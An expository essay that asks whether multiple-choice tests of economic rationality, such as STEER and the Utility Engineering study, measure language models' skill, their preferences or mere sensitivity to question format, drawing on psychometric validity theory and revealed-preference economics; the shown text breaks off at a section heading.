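# Do multiple-choice tests of economic rationality measure the preferences of language models?

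## What these tests ask and what it means for a test to be valid

A language model is a computer program trained on large quantities of text to produce text. People increasingly let these programs advise on decisions or make them, so researchers have begun to test how they decide. One common method gives a model multiple-choice questions from decision theory and economics, and counts one answer to each question as correct. Researchers treat the total score as a measure of "economic rationality", and sometimes as evidence of what the model prefers. A score may support one of these interpretations but not the other.

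A simple question of this kind runs as follows:

> Which would you choose?
>
> A. $50 for certain.
>
> B. A 60% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing.

A test-maker who goes by average payoff multiplies each amount by its probability and adds the results. Option A averages $50 and option B averages 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 = $60, so the test-maker marks B correct. A question with one option fixed in advance as correct is a keyed item, and the list of correct options is the scoring key. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar sample question, a choice between a guaranteed $10,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or nothing. Another sample question, about two job offers, includes an instruction to maximize expected salary. The $50 item has no such instruction, which is an important difference.

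### Lotteries, utility and the axioms

Economists call any option with known outcomes and known probabilities a lottery, whether or not anybody is gambling. Option B is a lottery, and so, trivially, is option A, which has a single outcome with probability 1. Utility is a number that stands for how desirable an outcome is to a particular agent. The expected utility of a lottery, as Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, defines it, is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the two options above:

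EU(A) = u($50)

EU(B) = 0.6 × u($100) + 0.4 × u($0)

The utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we may set u($0) at 0 and u($100) at 1. An agent then prefers B exactly when u($50) is below 0.6. If the agent's utility rises linearly with money, u($50) is 0.5 and the agent takes B. Such an agent is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks options by average payoff alone. An agent whose utility follows the square root of the payoff prefers A.

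The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to measure a utility such as u($50), a procedure that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The investigator varies the chance of the best outcome until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the sure thing. If an agent finds $50 exactly as good as a 70% chance of $100, its u($50) is 0.7. Neither answer to the $50 item is a mistake, and a single answer gives a bound on u($50). Choosing A puts it at 0.6 or above, and choosing B puts it at 0.6 or below.

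Why should anyone rank lotteries by expected utility at all? In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the rule follows from a few conditions, or axioms, on preferences:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Ties are allowed.
- Transitivity. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. An agent that breaks this rule may pay for a series of trades that leaves it holding what it began with.
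- Continuity. If Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Some chance of $100 must match a sure $50.
- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent that prefers $50 to a 60% chance of $100 must also prefer a 50% chance of $50 to a 30% chance of $100, since the second pair is the first pair with a coin flip in front of it.

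The last example also relies on the assumption that only the final probabilities matter, not the number of stages that produce them. Stefánsson lists this assumption separately.

If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The theorem does not specify the function's shape, so the agent need not be risk neutral, selfish, or even interested in money. The agent also does not need to calculate anything, because utility is only a numerical description of its preferences, as Stefánsson stresses. The axioms constrain patterns of choice rather than single choices, so nobody can violate transitivity or independence by answering the $50 item once. An agent that takes the $50 every time can satisfy every axiom. A test-maker can mark A wrong only by adding risk neutrality to the theory.

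Completeness is hard to test with multiple-choice questions that don't let the model abstain. Some economists treat preference as nothing more than choice, which is known as revealed preference theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this view completeness holds automatically wherever the agent has to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, and an agent may have no judgment about some pairs of options. A forced choice hides this, because a model that must print A or B will print one of them whether or not it has anything like a preference between them.

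### What makes a reading of a score valid

Psychologists also try to measure attributes they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for a postulated attribute that is assumed to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute in the test's name. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations, such as academic ambition, and look for other results that anxiety would produce and ambition would not.

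This work needs a theory that connects the construct to things people can observe, and Cronbach and Meehl concluded that a test user who rejects the theory cannot accept the validation. A reader who thinks a rational agent may dislike risk therefore has no reason to accept a score that counts risk aversion as an error on the $50 item, however carefully the test-maker checked the arithmetic. Citing Gulliksen, an earlier writer on testing, they also distinguished two effects of coaching. If coaching raises both test scores and school performance, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, its validity is poor.

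Consistency within one test is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that test scores depend on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they cited, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The two sets of ratings agreed because they shared a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore used "reliability" for agreement between very similar methods and "validity" for agreement between very different ones. They also asked for discriminant validity, meaning that a test should not correlate too highly with tests of other things. A thousand multiple-choice questions about lotteries share one method, so a model's consistency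 across them could come from its response to the lotteries or to the format.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same answers can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. He named two threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a test of rationality would if it contained only pairs of lotteries. Scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the property being measured, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can raise scores as well as lower them. Messick's examples include stray clues in a question's format and material that some test-takers already know well, and the latter is an obvious concern for a program trained on textbooks.

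The psychologists were writing about people, but their reasoning also applies to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, treats a model's capability as a construct in this sense, so different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree to some degree if they measure the same thing. For tests with no answer key, Alexander and Kling (2026) draw on economists who use surveys to value goods that have no market price, such as clean rivers, in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. Their terms, together with Messick's, apply to the $50 item as follows.

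| Term | Meaning | Example from risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent validity | Different ways of measuring the same property agree | A model that picks the $50 also names $50 or less when asked, in open text, for the smallest sure sum it would take in place of the lottery |
| Theoretical validity | Answers move as theory predicts | Raising the chance of $100 from 60% to 90% never moves a model from B to A |
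| Criterion validity | The score agrees with or predicts the conduct it stands for | A model that picks the $50 also picks the safer contract when it spends a real budget |
| Construct-irrelevant variance | Something other than the property changes the score | The model switches its choice when the two options trade places |

A test can have one of these kinds of validity without the others. Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality and had each advise a household whether to vote for a clean-up at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended a yes vote at $3,000 in every trial at a household income of $75,000. In an earlier round, when asked for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000, it gave median answers from $575 to $1,650. The two newest models passed every theoretical test that the researchers could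 score, yet their answers implied values for the clean-up roughly four and six times the average among human respondents. The researchers conclude that passing shows that answers are coherent, but not whether they are right. They did not assess criterion validity, because the model never pays the tax.

### How benchmarks in general fare

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 12% used questions chosen purely because they were readily available, and another 27% used questions chosen partly for that reason. Only 16% used statistical tests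 or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

Their first two of eight recommendations are to define the property precisely and to design the test so that it isolates that property from unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format. The next three are to sample questions systematically and include reworded versions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, and check whether it has leaked into training data. The last three are to use proper statistics, study the errors, and argue openly for the validity of the result. They note that multiple choice, the only response format in 18.5% of the benchmarks, is easy to score but "can be gamed" and seldom resembles real use.

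The review covers benchmarks in general, so it cannot establish whether any particular test of economic rationality is sound. It also leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper. But one of its worked examples is close to the present case. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning". Concluding that a model is economically rational because it picks the option with the higher average overextends a result in the same way, and concluding that the model prefers that option goes even further beyond what was tested.

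### Three things a score could measure

A model's score on keyed items could reflect its skill at finding the answer that a theory prescribes, or its own preferences, if it has any. It could also reflect how the question is presented, including the order of the options, the wording and the demand for a single letter. The total score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

A test could include ten versions of the $50 item, with the sure $50 always listed first and the chance of winning $100 rising from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. If the key marks the option with the higher average payoff as correct, the lottery is the right answer from 55% upwards. Three models could each score eight out of ten for different reasons. The first chooses by average payoff but gets two items wrong through arithmetic errors. The second is consistently risk-averse, with a u($50) of 0.7, so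 it declines the lottery at 55% and 65% and agrees with the key everywhere else. The third calculates averages perfectly but picks whichever option is listed first when the averages are within $20 of each other, so it also misses the items at 55% and 65%.

Further questions would tell them apart. If the tester reverses the order of the options, the risk-averse model makes the same two "errors", while the order-sensitive model still scores eight but now misses the items at 35% and 45%. If the tester adds an instruction to maximize the average payoff, the risk-averse model can get full marks if it can do the arithmetic, while the careless calculator may still make mistakes. A real model's answers can reflect a mix of skill, consistent leanings and sensitivity to layout.

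Researchers disagree about what these tests mainly measure. Some think they measure competence, as an economics exam does. Others think models have stable preferences that a large enough set of choices can reveal. Sceptics think the results mainly reflect how the questions are asked. Resolving the dispute depends on four questions: whether a risky choice should be scored as having only one right answer; how much of the score is due to the answer format; whether worked examples and requests for an explanation in the prompt reveal a preference or change it; and whether the preferences a model states when asked directly match those researchers infer from its choices.

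## The view that the tests measure economic competence

The most developed case for treating these tests as exams comes from STEER, the benchmark with the questions about the guaranteed $10,000 and the two job offers. Developers had started to use language models as agents that make decisions, and Raman and colleagues built STEER as a general way to test whether such an agent was reliable enough to trust. They treat rationality as a set of capabilities, so a test can measure whether a model can do what economic theory requires. On this view, the model's own preferences, if it has any, hardly matter, just as an exam on insurance doesn't measure whether a student insures her own house.

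### Why there could be an answer key

The argument rests on a mature theory of how a decision-maker should choose. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on it for more than a century and have produced axioms, theorems and a long list of common human mistakes. Raman and colleagues do not think the theory settles every decision, so they look for tests in which one answer is well defined.

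Economic theory sometimes prescribes a clear answer, since no agent should accept less utility when more is available. When theory leaves the choice open, as it does in many games, the test-maker can specify the desired behaviour in the question, for example by asking for a strategy from a Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). Even without such an instruction, the test-maker can mark a strictly dominated strategy wrong, because it has a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the other players do. Test-makers can also draw on axioms such as transitivity and on classic experiments in which people contradict themselves.

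Writing the goal into the question helps defend this view, because the right answer is then the same for every agent, even a risk-averse one.

### From 64 elements to 24,500 questions

Raman and colleagues divide economic rationality into 64 "elements", each a capability that a test can measure, and group them into four settings.

| Setting | What the agent has to do | Examples of elements |
|---|---|---|
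| Foundations | Handle the mathematics and reasoning that everything else relies on | Computing an expected value; working out what another person wrongly believes |
| Decisions in single-agent environments | Choose for itself, with or without chance | Transitivity; ignoring money already spent |
| Decisions in multi-agent environments | Choose when the outcome also depends on others | Best response to an opponent's move; reasoning backwards from the end of a game |
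| Decisions on behalf of other agents | Combine other people's preferences | Counting votes under different rules; choosing an auction format |

They turned 49 of the elements into questions. For each element, they wrote templates containing a sample question and instructions for writing a good one, then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate more questions of the same kind. One template for the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing a project because of what it has already cost, is about a factory. The market changes, the factory's projected value falls, and the manager must either pay the remaining cost or abandon the factory. The template has named blanks in place of the numbers. From it, GPT-4 Turbo generated a story about software that a competitor had overtaken, with the same blanks in the same roles. In both stories, the right answer is to abandon the project if finishing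 it costs more than it will now bring in.

Templates differ in subject matter, which Raman and colleagues call the domain, and in difficulty, which they express as a school grade from 1 to 13. Arithmetic questions with more digits get a higher grade, as do expected utility questions with more possible outcomes. Raman and colleagues concede that the grades are somewhat arbitrary. Each combination of element, domain and grade has five templates.

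The result was 24,500 questions, an average of 500 per element. After a program removed the badly formatted ones, two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.54% of them valid. The lowest rate for any element was 97%. If the sample is typical, around 360 questions in the whole set are faulty, too few to change the overall scores much. But the checkers assessed whether each question captured its element at the intended difficulty, not whether the element belongs in a definition of rationality.

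### What the questions require

In the sample question for transitivity, the model is told that it would rather play tennis than go for a run, and would rather run than swim. It then has to choose between tennis and swimming, which only requires combining the two statements. A model that somehow disliked tennis would still have to answer "tennis". Passing shows that a model can draw the inference, but not that its own choices are transitive. To test that, an experimenter would have to offer the three pairs separately, without stating any preferences, and check whether the choices form a cycle.

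One version of the job question is mostly arithmetic. Job P pays $75,972. Job Q pays $69,183 plus a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus, and the model has to choose the job with the higher expected salary. The bonus is worth 0.5534 × $15,882 = $8,789 on average, so Q's expected salary is $77,972, which is $2,000 more than P's.

In the sample question for the certainty effect, the model has to supply the preferences itself. It first chooses between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so an agent that obeys the independence axiom and takes the sure $30 should also take the 25% chance of $30. Choosing the chance of $45 both times also satisfies the axiom. STEER's overall score adds results on questions like this to results on questions like the tennis one, although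 only the certainty question depends on anything resembling a preference.

The names of the elements can also mislead. STEER's "independence over lotteries" element tests whether a preference between two lotteries survives the introduction of a third option, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is about mixing lotteries. The certainty question comes closer to testing that axiom. A user who looked up a model's "independence" score to check the axiom would get the wrong information.

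### The dependency graph and the report card

Raman and colleagues link each element to the simpler ones that it builds on. For instance, to eliminate dominated strategies from a game step by step, an agent must read a table of payoffs, reason about what others know, find a best response and recognize a dominated strategy. If a model fails at the advanced task, a user can follow the links back to see which of the simpler ones it also fails.

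A model that succeeds at the advanced element but fails at its prerequisites is more suspicious, because it may fail if the problem's wording changes. To measure this, Raman and colleagues take every prerequisite on which the model scored lower than on the advanced element and add up the differences. A model that scores 0.6 on the advanced element and 0.5 and 0.2 on two prerequisites gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A model with no weaker prerequisites gets zero.

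This check exposed a flaw in STEER. Models generally did worse at eliminating dominated strategies step by step than at finding Nash equilibria, although the second skill is supposed to build on the first. Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions did not adequately represent games that a player can solve by elimination. In Messick's terms, the test was too narrow. Raman and colleagues deserve credit for a design that could reveal this.

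The results go into a report card. The user picks the elements, domains, grades and scoring method, and can choose to give a model better grades for reproducing human biases, which makes sense if the model will substitute for human subjects in an experiment. The same answers can therefore earn a good or a bad report, depending on the user's purpose.

### How the models of 2024 scored

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, but their overall table gives scores for only 13. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.61% of questions correctly, the highest score, followed by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with 61.69% and Meta's Llama-2 70b with 41.73%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) did not reliably beat random guessing. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how well current models perform.

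Scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. On the foundations, GPT-4 Turbo scored about three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score. In grades 3 and 4 it scored about halfway, and from grade 9 onwards, where many questions involve tables of payoffs, it scored roughly at chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to chance from grade 7.

Scores also varied widely between domains, even for models with high averages. They varied most on sunk cost questions, where GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the most bias when the investment was a medical project. GPT-4 Turbo was worst at maximizing expected utility when the options were medical treatments. Its answers there became noisier, without leaning towards caution or risk. Raman and colleagues suspect that safety training led the model to treat medicine as a sensitive subject.

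This is hard to explain on the competence view, because someone who can multiply a probability by a salary can also multiply it by a number of patients. If the suspicion about safety training is right, the medical questions partly measured caution about medicine, so the score understates the model's skill. Otherwise, the model had learned something more limited than how to maximize expected utility.

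### Two formulas for one score

The percentage of correct answers is hard to compare across elements, because a guesser gets 50% with two options and 25% with four. Raman and colleagues therefore also report a "normalized accuracy". In the published paper, as in the preprint, they define it as the model's accuracy minus chance accuracy, divided by chance accuracy. If a is the model's accuracy and c is chance accuracy, the printed formula is

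(a − c) / c

They add that the result lies between −1 and 1, and they describe GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.3302 as closing a third of the gap between random guessing and perfect answers. That description fits a different formula, which divides by the distance from chance to a perfect score:

(a − c) / (1 − c)

With two options, c and 1 − c are both 0.5, so the formulas agree. With four options, c is 0.25 and 1 − c is 0.75, so the printed formula gives a result three times as large.

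| Correct answers | Two options, either formula | Four options, printed formula | Four options, gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Under the printed formula, a perfect score on four-option questions is 3, well outside the stated range, while scores under the gap formula always stay within it. On the same questions, a normalized accuracy of 0.33 corresponds to 33% correct under the printed formula and 50% under the gap formula. The stated range and the talk of closing a gap both suggest that the team used the gap formula and misprinted the definition.

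Their table does not settle the matter. Llama-2 70b's share of correct answers is 20 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but its normalized accuracy is only slightly lower, at 0.2897 compared with 0.3071. If both columns average over the same questions, neither formula readily explains why the gap in normalized accuracy is so small. The plain percentages are safer to use, although they also have a problem.

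### Scores below chance

Llama-2 7b, the smallest of Meta's Llama-2 models, got 9.06% of the questions right. Random guessing would have scored far higher on questions with two options. A model can only score this low by systematically picking wrong options or by often failing to pick one.

The second explanation is more likely for a small model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the most probable next token may not be A or B. It might instead start a sentence or repeat the question. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on supply and demand by an overlapping team, points out that such answers can make a model look worse than random guessing and are trivial to fix in any practical application. STEER's main score counts only correct answers, so a reply that names no valid option gets the same score as a wrong choice.

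Llama-2 7b's score of 9.06% shows how large the effect could be. If the model chose at random whenever it named a valid option, it would get that score by naming one only 18% of the time with two options per question, or 36% of the time with four. On either assumption, most of its replies were not choices, and STEER would have marked them as failures of rationality. Many of the models that scored below chance also improved when the prompt included solved examples, as one would expect if they had trouble with the format.

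In the follow-up, Raman and colleagues compare only the probabilities that a model assigns to the valid options, and report separately how often its top token was something else. The 2024 score combined failures to pick a valid option with bad choices among the valid ones, so a strongly negative score is poor evidence that a model chooses irrationally. Mildly negative scores for the best models are harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo scored −0.121 on finding a best response, and it may have misread the payoff tables.

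### What kind of evidence the authors supply

Raman and colleagues call their results lower bounds, since better prompts might improve performance. They acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison. Their answer key assumes risk neutrality where the axioms leave a choice open, and they describe it as an easily understood reference point, not the right answer for every circumstance.

A better prompt can reveal skill that a test missed, but a test can also credit a model with skill it lacks, so a score is not necessarily a lower bound. STEER's equilibrium questions may have given such undeserved credit, since models passed them while failing at the eliminations those questions were supposed to build on.

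Their best evidence is that they listed what the theory requires and produced questions to cover the list, whereas many benchmarks start from whatever questions are available. The decline in scores at higher grades is weaker support, because almost any exam sorted by difficulty would produce it. Another worry is that GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the questions and took the test. The follow-up partly addresses this, since replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the question-writer did not change how models performed there. The 2024 study has no evidence of criterion validity, because nobody checked whether models with high scores made better decisions outside the test.

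### Later scores and the effect of training

The project has continued to grow. MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, advertised a talk on it that covered 124 elements. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports later scores for models on a collection of questions whose main source is STEER.

| Model | Foundations | Single-agent decisions | Multi-agent decisions | Decisions for others |
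|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3% | 75.6% | 37.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 84.1% | 62.5% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6% | 75.1% | 63.0% | 74.0% |

The last of these is a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters, a size at which models in the 2024 study could not reliably beat guessing. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the difference between 63.61% and these figures does not measure progress. The figures are still some evidence that training in step-by-step reasoning raises scores, which is easy to explain if the tests measure competence. These models are now old, and their scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

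Some results remained strangely low. On trigger strategies, which are rules for repeated games such as "cooperate until the other player defects", GPT-4o scored 17.6% and Google's Gemma-2-9b scored 2%. Random guessing would score 2% only if each question had fifty options. The models may have repeatedly made the same mistake or answered in the wrong format, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe STEER's game theory questions as noisier than the rest, and removed ambiguous items before building a training set.

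Zhou and colleagues then gave 1,800 training questions from the 15 hardest categories to QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, which agreed with the answer key on 868 of them. They used only those 868 solutions as worked examples. This is a sensible way to collect correct reasoning, but it can't detect errors in the key, because it would have discarded a right answer to a wrongly keyed question along with the wrong answers.

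The training provides the best evidence for the competence view. Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the worked solutions, and then on the questions with rewards for correct answers. They tested it on 300 new questions and also had it play games, some against itself and some against fixed opponents. They report clear improvements on the questions and more rational play in the games, although the training included no interaction with other players. This resembles Gulliksen's favourable case of coaching, in which the score and the performance it stands for rise together.

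The evidence is limited. Each game had only ten or twenty trials. In the games that the model played against itself, success meant reaching a Nash equilibrium, and some of the questions were also about Nash equilibria. The training set's sources included payoff tables labelled with their equilibria. The model may have learned to find equilibria and applied that skill in the games, which is a real skill but a much narrower one than economic rationality.

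## The view that models have stable preferences that choices can reveal

Economists who study shoppers or investors can't say in advance what anyone ought to want, so they check whether a person's choices are consistent with each other instead of grading them against an answer key. If the choices are consistent, the economists work out a utility function that would produce them. Some researchers now do the same with language models, and treat a choice of the sure $50 as information about the model rather than as an error.

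### Dividing 100 points between two goods

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, with different prices each time. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all.

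Choices like these can contradict each other even though none of them is wrong on its own. Suppose meat costs 1 point per unit and tomatoes cost 2, and a shopper spends 100 points on 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 80 points, so economists infer that the shopper prefers the first basket. But at the second prices, the first basket would also have cost only 80 points, which implies that the shopper prefers the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can produce both choices. A shopper who bought 60 units of the cheaper good and 20 of the more expensive one each time would have been consistent, because neither basket would have been affordable at the other prices.

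The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. Chen and colleagues used Afriat's efficiency index to measure how close the model came to satisfying GARP. The index is the largest fraction of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear when both budgets shrink to 80 points, so the shopper scores 0.8.

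| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prices reworded | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the original questions, the model was more consistent than a representative sample of Americans. The sample's 347 people were split between the original questions and the two variations. The model also cut its purchases of a good more reliably than people did when the price rose. The budgets were hard enough to expose inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP.

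The scores dropped when Chen and colleagues made either of two changes that left the prices the same. One replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit". The other offered 11 points along the budget line as a list of options, which turned the task into multiple choice. People also became less consistent, but their scores fell by less. With the reworded prices, when the model divided money between itself and a stranger, it tended to shift towards the good that had become more expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen back on common phrases, such as "50-50 split" for an unfamiliar division and "all or nothing" for an unfamiliar list. They decided not to estimate the model's preferences under either change, because its choices no longer seemed to fit any utility function. But that also casts doubt on the estimates they did make, which hold for only one way of stating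 a price.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which an agent's preferences become less stable without lowering its score on the index. It also points out that scores depend on which budgets the agent faces. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if the violation involves an exact tie in cost.

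Consistency also doesn't show how an agent reaches its choices. Biologists have applied GARP to roundworms, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* points out that an animal can pass without reasoning at all. This weakens the case for taking a high score as a sign of intelligence, but it doesn't count against the claim that models have preferences, since a worm can have preferences too.

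### Fitting a utility function to hundreds of outcomes

GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and dividing points between two goods covers very little of what a model might care about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with only A or B allowed as an answer. They put most questions to a model ten times and also swapped the order of the options. This gave a percentage for each pair, such as 73% for the kayak. They criticize earlier work, including STEER, for treating economic preferences like "isolated quiz answers".

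To turn the percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for answers that vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the distance is 0.6 and the model should choose x about 73% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed percentages. The researchers then check whether these numbers predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

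The fitted utilities predicted choices better as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle and so broke transitivity. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When a question called for free text instead of a letter, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This result is useful because it comes from a different answer format, but the utilities don't explain a large minority of the answers.

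The same kind of utility function also fits the choices of later models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The evidence that coherence grows with scale is weaker. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found no such growth in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) when they made the options better or worse by degrees.

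Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities depended on how they put the question. They translated it into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue", and placed it inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models for which they present these checks, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary. But the outcomes include less poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and any two rankings that put the first near the top and the second near the bottom will correlate well, even if they disagree on many of the close comparisons.

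The obvious comparisons are also the ones a model could learn from what people write. Mazeika and colleagues think shared training data probably explains their finding that larger models have more similar utilities. They reply that the origin of a preference doesn't matter much if it is well organized and guides what the model does. That seems right, since people also pick up many of their preferences from others, but it leaves open whether the fitted utilities guide choices when the comparison is close.

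The order of the options matters most in close comparisons. GPT-4o answered "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and "A" again when Mazeika and colleagues swapped the two. The model chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they cut it to $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. As further evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict better when such cases are counted as 50-50.

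However, the same pattern would appear if the model had a moderate bias towards the letter A. The bias would decide the answer only when the options were close in value, and averaging over both orders would improve predictions in that case too. A model with this bias might slightly prefer the car to the $3,000 and still answer "A" every time. The probabilities the model assigns to each letter can help separate these explanations, which the chosen letters alone can't do.

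### Reading utilities from a model's own scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) use those probabilities to study what happens when someone delegates a financial decision to a model without saying how much risk to take. In their standard question, the model chooses between two portfolios for the year. One might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns spread around the average, so it represents risk. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model's next token is its choice.

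Before it produces a token, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. A rule known as softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If u(A) is the logit for the letter A, then

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / sum of exp(u(k)/τ) over all tokens k

The number τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. When τ is 1 and A's logit is 1 higher than B's, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, so the model picks A 73% of the time if it picks one of the two.

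Economists know this formula from elsewhere. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden used it to explain choices between a few distinct options. In his random utility model, a person's utility for each option has a systematic part, plus a random part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person takes whichever option has the highest total. Buchanan and Foster put the logit in the place of the systematic part:

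U(i) = u(i) + τ × ε(i)

Here ε(i) is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Token i is chosen if ε(j) is smaller than (u(i) − u(j))/τ + ε(i) for every other token j. For a fixed ε(i), the chance of this is the product of the separate chances for each j. Averaging that product over all values of ε(i) gives 1/K, where K is the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ) over all tokens, including i. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/τ) gives the softmax formula again. So a model that samples its next token behaves exactly like a chooser in McFadden's theory whose systematic utilities are the logits.

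Economists have to estimate the systematic part from choices when they study people. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, researchers can read the systematic part directly after asking a single question. For private models, Buchanan and Foster mostly asked each question 20 or more times and estimated the utilities from how often the model chose each letter.

The proof is correct, but it holds for every token a language model produces. A model that completes "two plus two equals" assigns a high logit to "4", so by the same proof "4" has a high utility. The formula doesn't distinguish a preference for an option from a prediction that its letter is the most likely next token. Buchanan and Foster recognize that the formula alone doesn't establish a stable preference, so they test whether the scores behave as utilities should when the question changes.

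### Six tests of consistency

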